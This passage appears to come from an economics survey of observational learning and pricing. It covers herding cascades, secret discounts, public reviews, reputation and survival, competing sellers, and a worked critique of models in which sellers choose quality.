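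For bad products, the share of time spent on learning does not shrink. In the running example, about 97% of them never reach the barrier, so the average number of buyers before learning stops is infinite if bad products are included. Continuing to learn costs the seller very little, because after four net refusals, which take a bad product 10 buyers on average, she could earn only about 0.014 per buyer by selling to everyone.

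### When refusals can also end learning

In most of the other markets in the previous section, the seller also stops after enough bad news, either by leaving or by selling to everyone at a low price. The walk then has a second barrier, b steps below the start, as well as one a steps above it. Sigman's formula gives the probability that a good product reaches the upper barrier first:

P = (1 − z⁻ᵇ)/(1 − z⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾).

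For a bad product, the probability is P/zᵃ, by the same comparison of sequences as before.

The average wait then follows from Wald's identity, which Žitković also proves. It states that the walk's average final position equals its average movement per buyer times the average number of buyers. A good product ends at a with probability P and at −b otherwise, so its average wait is

[aP − b(1−P)]/(2α−1).

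The same reasoning works for a bad product, with the drift reversed. The table applies these formulas to the examples from the previous section.

| Market | Barriers, in net sales | Average wait, good product | Average wait, bad product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | +4 only | 10 | Infinite |
| Worth 1 or 0, costs 0.5 | +5 and −4 | 11.8 | 9.7 |
| Worth 1.5 or 0.5, costs nothing | +3 and −2 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
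| Worth 1 or 0, costs 0.001, α = 0.6, δ = 0.955, initial belief 0.4 | +1 and −5 | 3.6 | 6.0 |

The lower barrier matters most for bad products, because it makes their average wait finite. It also slightly shortens the average wait for good products. In the second market, a good product would need 12.5 buyers on average to reach the upper barrier if the seller could never leave. With the lower barrier, the average wait falls to 11.8 buyers, but only because the seller gives up on some good products that start badly and would have taken longest to recover.

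In the last market, where learning can stop at a middle belief, 63% of bad products reach the upper barrier because one net sale is enough to reach it.

An exit barrier also moves slowly as the seller becomes more patient. In the second market, she can expect to earn at most 0.5λ per period in the future, because only a good product is worth more than it costs. At very low beliefs, charging the revealing price loses about 0.15 today. She must therefore leave by the time the belief falls below about 0.3 × (1−δ), so the number of net refusals she will tolerate grows no faster than the logarithm of her horizon.

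### How fast people learn without a seller

Until the seller stops, the public log-odds move towards the truth at a constant average speed, as they would if everyone could see buyers' signals. In many models without a seller, learning never stops completely but slows as people learn more.

*Learning from others and herding* (Vives, 2009) describes a model of this kind that Vives first published in 1993. In each period, a new generation of people tries to predict an unknown number. Each person has a private signal and sees the average prediction of every earlier generation, with random noise added. Predictions can take any value, so nobody gets stuck on a wrong choice as in a cascade. But as the public record improves, people put less weight on their own signals, so their predictions add less information to the record.

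The accuracy of the public record, A, is the inverse of its variance. The weight people put on their own signals is roughly proportional to 1/A. Each generation adds accuracy in proportion to the square of that weight, or 1/A², so A grows like the cube root of time. Without the noise, A would grow in proportion to time. In Vives's example, a level of accuracy that takes 10 more rounds to reach without noise takes about 1,000 with it.

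*How Fast Do Rational Agents Learn?* (Vives, 1990) shows that traders who learn from market prices do so at the same slow rate. The exception is a market in which a fixed share of traders already know the truth. These traders have nothing to learn from the public record, so they always act on their own information and keep adding it to the record at full speed.

Learning can be slower still when people choose between only two actions. In *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning*, Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017) study the standard queue but allow private signals to be arbitrarily strong, so that someone eventually overturns any wrong herd. If everyone could see earlier signals, the public's log-odds would grow in proportion to the number of people. When people see only actions, the log-odds always grow more slowly. With normally distributed signals, they grow like the square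 root of the logarithm of the number of people. Once growth follows this pattern, doubling the log-odds reached after 100 people takes a total of about 100 million people.

Learning slows because hardly anyone has a signal strong enough to outweigh a confident public belief, so seeing another person conform reveals little. For the same reason, a wrong herd can last a very long time. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues prove that the expected time until the last mistake is infinite with normal signals, but finite if very strong signals are common enough. People rarely switch actions, and the runs between switches can be very long.

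Adding more people to a group doesn't necessarily make it learn faster. Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014) study, in *Rational Groupthink*, a group whose members each receive a new private signal every period and see the others' past actions. They measure the speed of learning by how quickly the probability of a mistake falls in the long run. With normal signals, a group of any size learns more slowly than four people who share their signals. In a group of 1,000, actions therefore transmit at most 0.4% of the private information.

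In one of their examples, shop owners in separate towns sell the same new product. Each learns about demand from how many people come in to ask about it and from the prices the other owners charge. If they all settle on the wrong price early on, each owner may soon have strong evidence against it from their own shop, but they keep charging it because all the others seem to agree it is right.

Harel and colleagues assume that nobody looks ahead, which leaves open whether more patient people would do better. *The Social Learning Barrier* (2025) proves that even when people are patient, the slowest learner's speed stays below a fixed bound, whatever strategies they use and however large their network is. A planner who designed everyone's strategy could come close to this bound. In an experiment in *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), larger groups learned faster when people could see one another's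 signals as well as their actions, but not when they could see only actions.

A monopolist avoids the slowdown because she can change the price as buyers become more confident. The people in Hann-Caruthers and colleagues' queue always face the same choice, so nearly everyone does the same thing as the public belief approaches certainty. If the price always equalled the product's expected value, as in Avery and Zemsky's model, every decision would be equally informative, and the log-odds would again grow in proportion to the number of buyers. The monopolist's revealing price has the same effect when there are only two possible signals. With many signals, her most profitable price need not be the one from which the public learns most.

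## Hidden prices, public reviews, informed sellers and rivals

The monopolist's experiments work only if later buyers know what price each earlier buyer faced. But many sellers negotiate or give discounts in private, so later buyers may know that someone bought and not know why.

### Secret discounts

Suppose later buyers see purchases but not prices, and expect the seller to follow the policy that was best when prices were public. They then assume she offered the first buyer a price of 0.7. If she secretly charges 0.3 instead, she gives up 0.05 on average today, but the first buyer is certain to buy, and the purchase raises later buyers' belief to 0.7. At δ = 0.95, this one discount would raise her expected total profit from 8.63 to about 9.39, even if she charged the prices buyers expect afterward.

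In their 2001 paper, Bose and colleagues look for equilibria in which the seller does not randomise and her price depends only on what she and the buyers believe about quality (a pure Markov strategy). Buyers can then use the strategy to work out the prices they didn't see. If the strategy starts with the revealing price, a patient seller will gain from secretly cutting her price at some point, so rational buyers cannot expect her to keep to it.

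The pooling price avoids this problem. Buyers who expect it learn nothing from a sale, so the seller cannot impress them with a secret discount. A secret increase would backfire, because later buyers would attribute a sale to the usual low price but would take a refusal as a sign that the price had been high and the buyer's signal low. A patient seller therefore sells to everyone from the first buyer onwards, and an impatient seller does the same if signals are noisy (a precision of about 0.618 or less).

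In the running example, the seller earns 6 with hidden prices instead of 8.63 with public ones, so she would pay up to 2.63 for a credible way to publish her prices. Buyers do better with hidden prices, keeping 4 of the total expected value of 10 rather than at most 1.37.

The result depends on the restriction to pure Markov strategies. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that buyers might be able to make the seller charge the revealing price by punishing her if she departs from some pattern in past prices. They leave out randomised prices because the seller and the buyers would then draw different conclusions from the same sale, which would make the problem intractable.

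Secret discounts work on naive buyers, who believe that everyone before them paid the posted price. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch suggested in 1998 that sellers might win over later buyers this way. In the running example, the seller could post 0.7 and charge 0.3, then post 0.845 and charge 0.5, and so on for four buyers. All four would buy, raising the public belief to 0.967, and she could then openly charge every later buyer 0.927. This plan earns about 17.2, twice her profit with public prices. It also works equally well for good and bad products, whereas with public prices the belief gets that high for only 3.4% of bad products.

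She never learns these four buyers' signals, but she doesn't need them, since she can bring buyers to the same belief whatever the signals are. Bose and colleagues add that when the revealing price earns more today, she won't always want to discount. She might sell at the full price anyway, and if she doesn't, she can still offer the next buyer a discount.

### Reviews make every sale an experiment

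So far, buyers have learned from one another's decisions but not from one another's experience with the product. If buyers publish reviews, a sale is informative at any price, and a refusal may be less informative than a sale because it produces no review. The market can then learn more when the price is low than when it is high.

Suppose two buyers arrive in each period, neither with a private signal. A good product is worth 1 to one buyer and 0.9 to the other, a bad product is worth nothing to either, and each unit costs 0.4 to make. If the buyers believe the product is good with probability one half, a price of 0.5 sells one unit for a profit of 0.1. A price of 0.45 sells two units for the same total profit but produces two reviews instead of one. Reviews help the seller decide whether to stay in the market, so she prefers the lower price if she cares at all about the future. If the second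 buyer valued a good product at slightly less than 0.9, the seller would still give up a little profit today to make the second sale.

Bonatti's *Menu Pricing and Learning* studies this trade-off for a monopolist that offers a menu of quantities at different prices. Buyers know their own tastes, but nobody knows the product's quality, and every unit sold adds to a noisy public signal about it. At first, the firm sells every type of buyer more than would maximise current profit. As information accumulates, each additional sale reveals less, and the firm concentrates on the buyers who will pay most. It may eventually stop serving the least keen buyers even if the product is good, because offering them a cheap option makes it harder to charge the others a high price.

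Netflix's early DVD rental plans fit this account. Bonatti reports that between 2002 and 2005 the menu grew from two plans to eight, and its price range widened from $12–$20 to $5–$48 a month. But one successful firm is weak evidence for the model, and Bonatti suggests that competition from Blockbuster may explain some of the price cuts in 2005.

Bonatti adapts a 1997 model by Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki, in which two firms compete on price while the market learns how their products differ. In another Bergemann and Välimäki model, a new firm enters with a product of uncertain value. Bose and colleagues note that a monopolist in their herding model can stop learning by selling to everyone. In models like Bergemann and Välimäki's, each sale produces a public signal, so learning stops only if a competitor's low price takes the sales away.

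A seller who thinks buyers underestimate her has a further reason to start with low prices. *Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) models drivers on an online platform whose customers grade them. A lower price makes a sale, and therefore a grade, more likely. Drivers from a minority group who are better than customers believe expect their grades to improve their reputation, so they gain from low introductory prices. The more customers underestimate them, the lower their optimal price. As grades accumulate, each new one matters less, and the price approaches the one that would maximise profit if the driver's quality were known.

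Public reviews also give buyers a reason to wait. At a fixed price of 0.5, a review of precision 0.7 is worth 0.1 to an undecided buyer before discounting, like the free signal in the earlier adoption problem. But if everyone waits, nobody writes the review. The seller can avoid this by cutting today's price or by making clear that the later price will depend on the review. If she will charge 0.7 after a good review and 0.3 after a bad one, waiting gains the buyer nothing. *Price Cuts and the Information in Purchases* (Lukyanov and Azova, 2026) cites Papanastasiou and Savva (2017) for the general point that a monopolist may choose a different price path when buyers can wait for reviews.

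### Survival as a signal

A seller who knows her product is good expects reviews to help her, which affects her decision to stay in business. *Reputation and Survival* (Bar-Isaac, 2003) studies this decision for a monopolist who sells one unit per period. She never quits if she knows her product is good, but if she learns about its quality only as fast as her customers do, a long enough run of bad luck makes her quit.

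*Self-Confidence and Survival* (Bar-Isaac, 2001) sets out an earlier version of the model. Buyers in the model have no private signals. Each sale is a success or a failure, and everyone sees which. Competing buyers bid the price up to the probability of success. Suppose a good product succeeds 70% of the time and a bad one 30%, each unit costs 0.5, and δ = 0.95. Reputation then moves just as it does when buyers' signals become public, and the price is 0.3 + 0.4λ.

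An uninformed seller faces a one-armed bandit problem. If she starts with a belief of one half that her product is good, she quits once failures outnumber successes by three, when her belief has fallen to 0.073. A seller whose product is good quits this way about 7.9% of the time.

An informed seller's decision to stay is itself evidence, because a bad seller expects further failures and has less reason to put up with losses. This doesn't mean that all bad sellers quit at once. If they did, staying would prove that a seller was good and would earn her the top price forever, so bad sellers would want to stay. Nor can bad sellers always stay, since the price would then sink so low that they would prefer to leave. In Bar-Isaac's equilibrium, they therefore randomise once their reputation falls below some level λ₀. They stay with probability

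d = [λ/(1−λ)] / [λ₀/(1−λ₀)],

which is just low enough to bring the reputation of anyone who stays back up to λ₀. At that level, a bad seller is indifferent between staying and leaving, so a good seller strictly prefers to stay.

With the numbers above, λ₀ is about 0.386. After one net failure, the seller's reputation drops to 0.3, and a bad seller quits with probability of about 32%. If the seller stays, her reputation recovers to 0.386 and her price to 0.454, so she loses less than 0.05 on the next sale. The uninformed seller would carry on even at a belief of 0.155, where she loses about 0.14 on each sale. The good seller can outlast any run of bad luck because buyers take her staying as good news, which limits her losses.

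Patience lowers λ₀, but a good seller survives at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. There are other equilibria. In one, buyers believe that good sellers always quit, and nobody trades. Bar-Isaac argues for the equilibrium in which good sellers survive because it is the limit of equilibria in which sellers occasionally cannot quit and a better starting reputation never makes buyers think worse of a seller who stays.

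### Underpricing to earn good reviews

Bar-Isaac's seller chooses only whether to trade. If an informed seller also sets her own price, buyers may infer something from it, and it may affect their reviews. In *Reputational Underpricing*, Aleksenko and Kohlhepp (2025) cite evidence that restaurants and hotels get better ratings when they charge less, and ask whether this leads a firm to price below what customers would pay.

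The firm knows whether its product is worth 1 or some lower amount L. Customers see past reviews and the current price, but not past prices. Each customer's experience also depends on luck or taste, which becomes clear only after the purchase. A customer leaves a good review only if the product is good and the experience was good enough given the price, so one good review proves that the product is good. Without reviews, the firm's reputation declines.

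Consider a good firm whose reputation has sunk so low that customers will pay only L. Let R₁ be the share of customers who would leave a good review at a price of L, let R₀ be the larger share at a price of zero, and let r be the discount rate per customer. A review would let the firm charge 1 instead of L. But if it kept its price at L, a review would eventually arrive anyway, so an earlier review is worth only (1−L)/(R₁+r). Giving the product away therefore pays if

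(R₀ − R₁) × (1−L)/(R₁+r) > L.

Aleksenko and Kohlhepp prove that, when quality rarely changes and customers' expectations vary smoothly with the price, this comparison determines whether the firm underprices. If the inequality holds, every equilibrium has underpricing at low reputations and none at high ones. If it is reversed, the firm always charges what customers are willing to pay.

A more patient firm has a lower r, which makes underpricing more attractive, but the left-hand side is finite even at r = 0. The table shows the results of the test for a perfectly patient firm with L = 0.5 and normally distributed tastes, where customers leave a good review if their net benefit is at least 1.

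| Standard deviation of tastes | Good reviews at a price of 0.5 | Good reviews at a price of 0 | Gain from underpricing, per customer | Loss today, per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 50% | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 0.12 | 0.5 |

When customers' tastes vary little, almost nobody leaves a good review at the normal price, but a price cut produces many more good reviews. If tastes vary a lot, plenty of customers leave good reviews even at the normal price, so the firm can wait for one without giving up revenue. In a model with only two periods, a sufficiently patient firm always underprices in the first period because it has no later chance to build a reputation.

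When underpricing does occur, a low price signals high quality, because a bad firm cannot earn good reviews by giving its product away. Aleksenko and Kohlhepp find that consumers gain from underpricing. If the platform published past prices, later customers could take the discounts into account, and the firm would stop offering them. Buyers benefit from hidden prices, as in the herding model, but here some discounts remain even though buyers are fully rational.

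An informed seller's price doesn't always work as a signal. In *Quality at Stale Prices*, Lukyanov and colleagues model a firm that has a hidden type and also makes hidden choices about quality. A department that sees only the public record sets the price, so customers cannot infer the firm's type from the price.

### Competing sellers

A monopolist's cascade lasts because nobody has both the means and the motive to end it, but a rival who is losing all the customers might have both. In *Pricing in a Duopoly with Observational Learning*, Sayedi (2018) considers two firms that both know whose product is better, and customers who each have a private signal about it. If both firms charge the same fixed price, a cascade starts once one is two sales ahead. With signals of precision 0.7, the cascade favors the better firm about 84% of the time.

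If the firms can change their prices after each sale, learning can continue. In one equilibrium, each firm charges the most that a customer whose signal favours it would pay. If the better product is worth 1 and the other nothing, both firms start at 0.7. After a first sale by firm A, A charges 0.845 and B charges 0.5. Every customer still buys the product their signal favours, so every purchase reveals information, and prices converge to the products' true values. Neither firm tries to take the whole market, which Sayedi describes as coordination between patient firms. These prices leave customers no expected surplus.

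Other equilibria do have cascades, but only on the better product. If customers were about to settle on the worse one, the better firm could cut its price, below cost if necessary, until they followed their own signals again. It knows that most signals will favour it, so it would expect to regain its reputation after enough loss-making sales. The worse firm can't expect such a recovery and may let a cascade against it continue.

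Sayedi proves this for discount factors approaching 1, where any finite number of losses becomes negligible. The argument is weaker at a fixed discount factor, because the better firm needs more loss-making sales when customers are more confident in the wrong product. The model also assumes that customers do not treat prices as evidence of quality, even though both firms know which product is better.

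Competition does less to sustain learning when the firms are uninformed and short-sighted. In *The Implications of Pricing on Social Learning*, Arieli, Koren and Smorodinsky study two firms that know no more than the public. Their main theorem covers firms that maximise profit on the current customer. If signals are unbounded, meaning that arbitrarily strong ones sometimes occur, the market always learns which product is better, as it does when prices are fixed.

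If signals are bounded, whether the market learns depends on how many customers have signals close to the maximum strength. Arieli, Koren and Smorodinsky prove that it learns only if such customers become vanishingly rare as signals approach that maximum. One might instead expect many such customers to help the market learn, because they have strong reasons to resist the crowd.

This is because the leading firm must lower its price to everyone to win over the last few dissenters. If there are hardly any dissenters near the limit, the extra sales don't make up for the discount, so the firm leaves them to its rival, and their purchases keep informing the market. If there are many, the leader cuts its price enough to capture them all. The rival then sells nothing even at a price of zero, and learning stops.

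Signals that can only be high or low fail this condition, because a sizeable share of customers always has the strongest possible signal. Learning therefore stops in a market of short-sighted firms with such signals, so competition alone is not enough to prevent cascades. In Sayedi's model, however, patient, informed firms can keep learning going with equally simple signals.

### When information hurts the seller who reveals it

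For the monopolist with public prices, a more informative record always raised future profit. Lukyanov and Azova show that this does not always hold for a small firm that competes with a larger one. Neither firm in their model knows whose product is better. Two buyers arrive in turn, and some of the larger firm's customers would consider switching, but only after paying to inspect the smaller firm's product. The second buyer sees which product the first one bought, but not whether the first buyer compared the two.

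Suppose the small firm offers a discount just large enough to make comparing worthwhile for these customers. If the first buyer still chooses the larger firm, that is mild evidence against the small firm's product and may stop the second buyer from inspecting it. If the first buyer chooses the small firm, that is evidence in its product's favor, but it cannot persuade more customers to compare, because everyone open to switching would have compared anyway. Making the first purchase public therefore reduces the small firm's sales on average.

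Suppose 20% of buyers always choose the small firm, 60% always choose the larger one and 20% are open to switching. Signals have a precision of 0.7, both firms start at a list price of 1, and δ = 0.95. If the small firm cuts its price to 0.7, it sells to 30% of first buyers on average instead of 20%, so it earns 0.21 instead of 0.20. But it also loses sales to the second buyer worth about 0.046 today, because that buyer may no longer compare the firms. If the discount must apply to both buyers, it lowers total profit by about 0.026. If customers respond in this way, any discount between 25% and 33% raises profit from the first buyer but lowers total profit.

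Lukyanov and Azova also prove that the problem can remain when the small firm may choose any price. For every signal precision strictly between one half and 1, and every positive discount factor, there are markets in which the firm would offer a discount if the two buyers' products were unrelated in quality, but keeps its list price because their quality is the same. The result holds even at δ = 1, so patience doesn't rule this out.

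The small firm suffers because it may be unable to change its price after the first sale. The monopolist could always respond to news, so information never left her worse off on average. If the small firm is certain to set the next price, it can withdraw the discount after bad news and take advantage of good news, so the discount becomes worthwhile again. In any market of this kind, the firm offers a discount once the probability that it will set the next price is high enough.

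## When the seller chooses quality

The sellers discussed so far could not change the quality of their product. Many real sellers can improve it by spending money or effort, as when a cook takes more care over each dish. Better quality makes a sale more likely, and a sale makes later buyers more optimistic. A seller who secretly improves quality can expect to raise her reputation, whereas an uninformed seller who experiments with prices expects hers to stay the same on average.

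*Endogenous Quality in Social Learning* (Lukyanov and colleagues, draft of October 2025) adds a choice of quality to the fixed-price market. Before each buyer arrives, the seller supplies either high quality at cost c or low quality for free. The buyer's private signal is about that particular unit. The seller pays for high quality whether or not the buyer buys.

### The return on quality

Suppose the public belief is in the learning region, where buyers follow their signals. A high-quality unit then sells with probability α and a low-quality one with probability 1−α. Let V⁺ be the seller's expected discounted profit from the next period onwards if she makes a sale today, and V⁻ the same after a refusal. High quality is worth

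α(p + δV⁺) + (1−α)δV⁻ − c,

and low quality is worth

(1−α)(p + δV⁺) + αδV⁻.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the net gain from high quality:

(2α−1)[p + δ(V⁺ − V⁻)] − c.

The factor 2α−1 is the increase in the chance of a sale. A sale brings in the price today and raises the seller's discounted future value by δ(V⁺ − V⁻). In a cascade, quality affects neither sales nor beliefs, so the net gain from investing is −c and the seller never invests.

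In the main numerical example of Lukyanov and colleagues, a high-quality unit is worth 1 to the buyer, the price is 0.40, signals have a precision of 0.75, the discount factor is 0.92 and high quality costs the seller 0.22. High quality raises the chance of a sale by 0.5, so it earns an extra 0.20 today. This is slightly less than it costs, so a seller who ignored the future would never invest. A small future benefit is enough to make investing worthwhile, since the net gain is positive once V⁺ exceeds V⁻ by more than about 0.043.

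### Does investment peak at middling reputations?

Lukyanov and colleagues conclude that investment is zero in both cascades and highest at intermediate reputations, an inverted U. The formula implies zero investment in the cascades, but the peak at intermediate reputations does not hold in their own example, which can be solved by hand.

At a price of 0.40, the learning region covers beliefs from 0.182 to 0.667. The odds at its upper edge are z² times the odds at its lower edge, and each decision multiplies or divides the odds by z, so the region is always two steps wide. One sale starts a buying cascade from any belief above 0.4, and one refusal starts a cascade in which nobody buys from any belief below 0.4.

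This means that the seller's expected profit is the same at every belief in the upper half of the region (call it U) and the same at every belief in the lower half (call it L). A buying cascade is worth 0.40/(1−0.92) = 5, since she sells to everyone and supplies low quality for free. A refusal cascade is worth nothing. If she invests in both halves,

U = 0.75 × (0.40 + 0.92 × 5) + 0.25 × 0.92 × L − 0.22,

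L = 0.75 × (0.40 + 0.92 × U) − 0.22.

The solution is U ≈ 4.22 and L ≈ 2.99. At these values, the net gain from quality is positive in both halves, which confirms that investing in both is her best policy.

| Public belief | Seller's expected profit | Net gain from high quality |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.182 | 0 | −0.22 |
| Between 0.182 and 0.4 | 2.99 | 1.92 |
| Exactly 0.4 | 3.53 | 2.28 |
| Between 0.4 and 0.667 | 4.22 | 0.90 |
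| 0.667 or more | 5 | −0.22 |

Investment therefore forms a plateau. The incentive peaks only at 0.4, where the next decision starts a cascade one way or the other. Elsewhere it is about twice as strong in the lower half as in the upper half. A decision near the edge of a cascade can matter a great deal because it can tip the market into one. This contradicts Lukyanov and colleagues' reasoning that the incentive fades near the cascades because one more decision hardly affects future beliefs there.

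The proof of the single peak is inconsistent. It first argues that V is a concave function of the log-odds, meaning that each equal step up adds less value than the last. It then splits the future gain from a sale into the value of the step up to the current belief and the value of the step up from it, and treats one as falling and the other as rising. If V is concave, both fall as the belief rises, so the incentive would be strongest at the lowest reputations in the region.

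V is not concave, because it jumps from one flat level to the next. The argument for concavity applies only to beliefs inside the learning region, but at least one of the two possible next beliefs always lies outside it. The numerical method in the draft's appendix wouldn't reveal this, because the recommended grid has points one step apart and only one of them, 0.4 in the example, lies strictly inside the region. A graph drawn from that grid would show a peak at that point whatever the incentive was elsewhere.

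The same calculation rules out one of the draft's two dynamic patterns, the "Double Hump", in which the seller invests over two separate ranges of beliefs and pauses between them. With one profit level in each half of the region, the seller cannot pause in the middle. In the other pattern, "Early Resolution", reputation reaches the buying cascade with certainty. In the example, however, a seller who starts in the lower half and always invests still has a 31% chance of ending in the refusal cascade, because one in four high-quality units gets a low signal. Either way, learning lasts only about two buyers on average.

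### Do sharper signals discourage investment?

Lukyanov and colleagues argue that more precise signals can reduce investment because buyers herd sooner and the learning region shrinks. But they state in Proposition 3 that the region widens, and this is correct. The region's edges are at odds of K/z and Kz, where K is the buyer's hurdle and z rises with signal precision, so a larger z pushes them apart. A buyer with a more precise signal ignores it only when the public belief is more extreme.

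The table shows what happens when the precision changes and everything else in the example stays the same.

| Signal precision | Learning region | Net gain from quality, lower half | Net gain from quality, upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.31 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.67 | 1.92 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 to 0.86 | 3.52 | 0.85 |

In the upper half, however, the incentive falls slightly as the precision rises from 0.75 to 0.9. When signals are very precise, a seller can recover her reputation more reliably by investing again after a refusal, so she has less to lose from being refused. Shrinkage can't explain the fall, since the region has grown. The effect is too weak to stop her investing at any of these precisions.

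The draft also considers publishing the buyer's experience after each sale. Its formula for this case adds the term for the seller's profit after a refusal, but should subtract it. If these public reviews are as precise as private signals, a sale followed by a bad review is equally likely whatever the quality, so it drops out of the comparison. The correct net gain from high quality is (2α−1)[p + δ(V_G − V⁻)] − c, where V_G is the seller's expected future profit after a sale and a good review, and V⁻ is the same after a refusal. More precise reviews still strengthen the incentive to choose high quality, at least if the seller's future profits at each belief stay the same.

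### Why buy from a seller who has stopped trying?

A more basic problem is that the seller never supplies high quality in a buying cascade, and buyers who understand the equilibrium know this. The draft defines the public belief as the probability that the current unit is of high quality, so in a cascade that belief should be zero and buyers should refuse to pay 0.40. The cascade would then be worth nothing to the seller, instead of the reward of 5 that motivates all the investment above.

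That reward, the right to sell worthless units forever, is implausibly large. Solving the same equations with a higher cost shows that the seller would invest throughout the learning region at any cost up to about 1.37, even though a high-quality unit is worth only 1 to a buyer.

Buyers' behaviour in the learning region is also inconsistent with the seller's strategy. If she always invests there, buyers should be certain of high quality and ignore a low signal. They have reason to follow their signals only if they think she randomises, which she would do only if her net gain were exactly zero. In the draft, buyers decide using the public belief λ, but the updating rule starts from the probability that the seller's strategy assigns to high quality. These are equal only if she supplies high quality with probability λ.

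The problem arises because the seller chooses each unit's quality afresh and has no hidden characteristics, so past purchases give buyers no evidence about the next unit. Buyers could still use the record as a convention, for example by withdrawing their trust after a refusal, and that threat might make the seller supply quality. But this would be punishment, as in ordinary repeated games, and buyers would still have nothing to learn. If buyers ignored the record, the seller's net gain from supplying quality would be 0.20 − 0.22 = −0.02, so she would never supply it and nobody would buy.

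A commitment type gives buyers something lasting to learn about. Lukyanov and colleagues add a small probability of one in another version of the draft, and Pei (2022), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, also includes one. Let μ be the probability that the seller is committed to high quality, and let a be the probability that a strategic seller supplies it. A buyer then expects high quality with probability

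μ + (1−μ)a.

Even if a is zero in a buying cascade, buyers may be willing to pay because μ is high.

The commitment type also changes what buyers learn from a sale. Suppose buyers follow their signals, which have a precision of 0.75. If a strategic seller never supplies quality, a sale triples the odds that the seller is committed. If she supplies it half the time, a sale multiplies those odds by 1.5. If she always supplies it, a sale leaves the odds unchanged because the two types behave identically. A strategic seller therefore gains less reputation from providing quality when buyers expect her to provide it more often.

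### Quality at an inherited price

In the October 2026 version of *Quality at Stale Prices*, Lukyanov and colleagues rebuilt their model around a permanent commitment type. The firm's pricing department sees only the public record and can change the price only at random moments. Customers also arrive at random, and the public sees purchases but not the customers who leave without buying. Each purchase raises the firm's reputation μ, which drifts down between purchases.

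When a customer arrives, a strategic firm's net gain from high quality is

D × [p + V(after a sale) − V(now)] − c,

where D is the increase in the chance of a sale. This has the same form as the gain in the draft. The comparison is with the firm's present position because the public doesn't notice a customer who walks away.

In the worked example, a high-quality unit is worth 6 to a typical customer, signals have a precision of only 0.55, and the price is either 2.5 or 3. On average, one customer and one chance to change the price arrive per unit of time. Suppose customers expect no quality from a strategic firm. At a reputation of 0.75, the high price earns more per customer (2.45 against 2.20), so an impatient pricing department chooses it. At 0.5, the low price earns slightly more (1.55 against 1.50). The department switches prices at a reputation of about 0.55.

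Suppose the department posts a price of 3 at a reputation of 0.75 and then makes few sales. Reputation drifts down to about 0.5 before the department can cut the price, leaving the firm with a price it would no longer choose. Quality is unusually valuable at this point because each sale earns 3 instead of 2.5, and because customers are so evenly divided between buying and leaving that their signals have the most influence. High quality raises the chance of a sale by about 1.5 percentage points, which is worth 0.0447 today. At the low price, high quality would be worth only 0.035.

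Lukyanov and colleagues start from a firm that never supplies quality and calculate c*, the most it could gain at any reputation and price by secretly supplying quality once. If quality costs at least c*, never supplying it is optimal for a strategic firm. They prove that if the cost is slightly lower, there is an equilibrium in which the firm sometimes supplies quality at the inherited high price and never at the low one. For costs close enough to c*, the immediate return is less than the cost of quality at every reputation and price, so the firm would not supply it without the boost to its reputation.

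The result is delicate because its proof requires a very impatient firm. The formulas imply that c* exceeds the largest immediate return, 0.0447, by only about 0.0005 divided by the discount rate. One step of the proof is guaranteed to work if the discount rate is above about 3,000 per unit of time. At that rate, profit from the next customer is worth about 0.03% as much as profit from the present one, and reputation would change the firm's decision only if the cost fell within a range less than one five-millionth wide. The condition is crude and the result may hold for much more patient firms, but the proof doesn't establish that. In this example, the inherited price encourages quality almost entirely by raising the profit on today's sale.

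### How a quality episode ends

The firm supplies quality only while its reputation is in a narrow band around 0.5 and the old price is still in place. Three things can end such an episode:

- A customer buys, which lifts the firm's reputation above the band.
- The pricing department gets a chance to act and cuts the price to 2.5, which removes the incentive although the firm's reputation hasn't changed.
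- Nothing happens for long enough that the firm's reputation drifts out of the bottom of the band.

When the cost is just below c*, the band is so narrow that the third ending is by far the most likely. Of the other two, a price cut is about twice as likely as a purchase, because price changes arrive at rate 1 and strategic firms make sales at a rate of about 0.49.

Let ε be the gap between c* and the actual cost. Near its peak, the gain from quality is shaped like an upside-down parabola, so at a distance x from the peak the gain exceeds the cost by about ε − kx², for some constant k. This difference is positive only if x is below √(ε/k), so the width of the band is proportional to √ε. The firm can't supply quality with certainty inside the band, because customers would expect it and the gain would fall below the cost. Instead, it randomises, supplying quality with a probability proportional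 to ε − kx², which is at most of order ε.

Reputation drifts through the band at a roughly constant speed, so the time spent there is proportional to √ε. The expected number of high-quality units in one pass is therefore proportional to ε × √ε, or ε^(3/2). If the gap shrinks to a quarter, the firm supplies an eighth as many high-quality units on average. Lukyanov and colleagues prove that when the firm starts at the high price with a reputation of 0.75, its expected lifetime total, including any return visits to the band, scales with the same power of ε.

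In this example the band is also hard to reach. After the firm's reputation falls below 0.55, any chance to change the price leads to a cut. The reputation takes at least 13 units of time to drift from 0.55 to 0.5, and chances to change the price arrive once per unit on average, so the probability that none arrives during a given descent is at most about 2 in a million. Less frequent price changes would make the band easier to reach, but the theorem covers only parameters close to those of the example.

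Lukyanov and colleagues suggest food service as an application, where a server may make an effort for a customer who has not yet decided to order, but they don't name a chain whose pricing department uses only public information. They also don't conclude that slower price changes improve quality overall, since a different speed would change the firm's incentives at every level of reputation.

### When quality lasts

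Buyers also have reason to study the past if the product's quality changes slowly. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) studies a firm that has no commitment type to imitate. Its product stays good or bad until a shock arrives, which happens at rate φ. The product then becomes good if the firm is investing when the shock arrives and bad if it isn't. A car maker that invests in a better design, for example, benefits until the design becomes obsolete.

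Customers pay the expected value of the product, which equals the firm's reputation x. A good product therefore earns no more today than a bad one with the same reputation. Its advantage is that it will generate better news. If V_H(x) and V_L(x) are the values of a firm with a good and a bad product, the value of quality is Δ(x) = V_H(x) − V_L(x), and investing pays if

φ × Δ(x) > c.

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn show that Δ(x) is the discounted sum of reputational dividends, their term for the gains in reputation that a good product keeps producing. The discount rate is the interest rate plus φ, because the product may become obsolete before it produces those gains.

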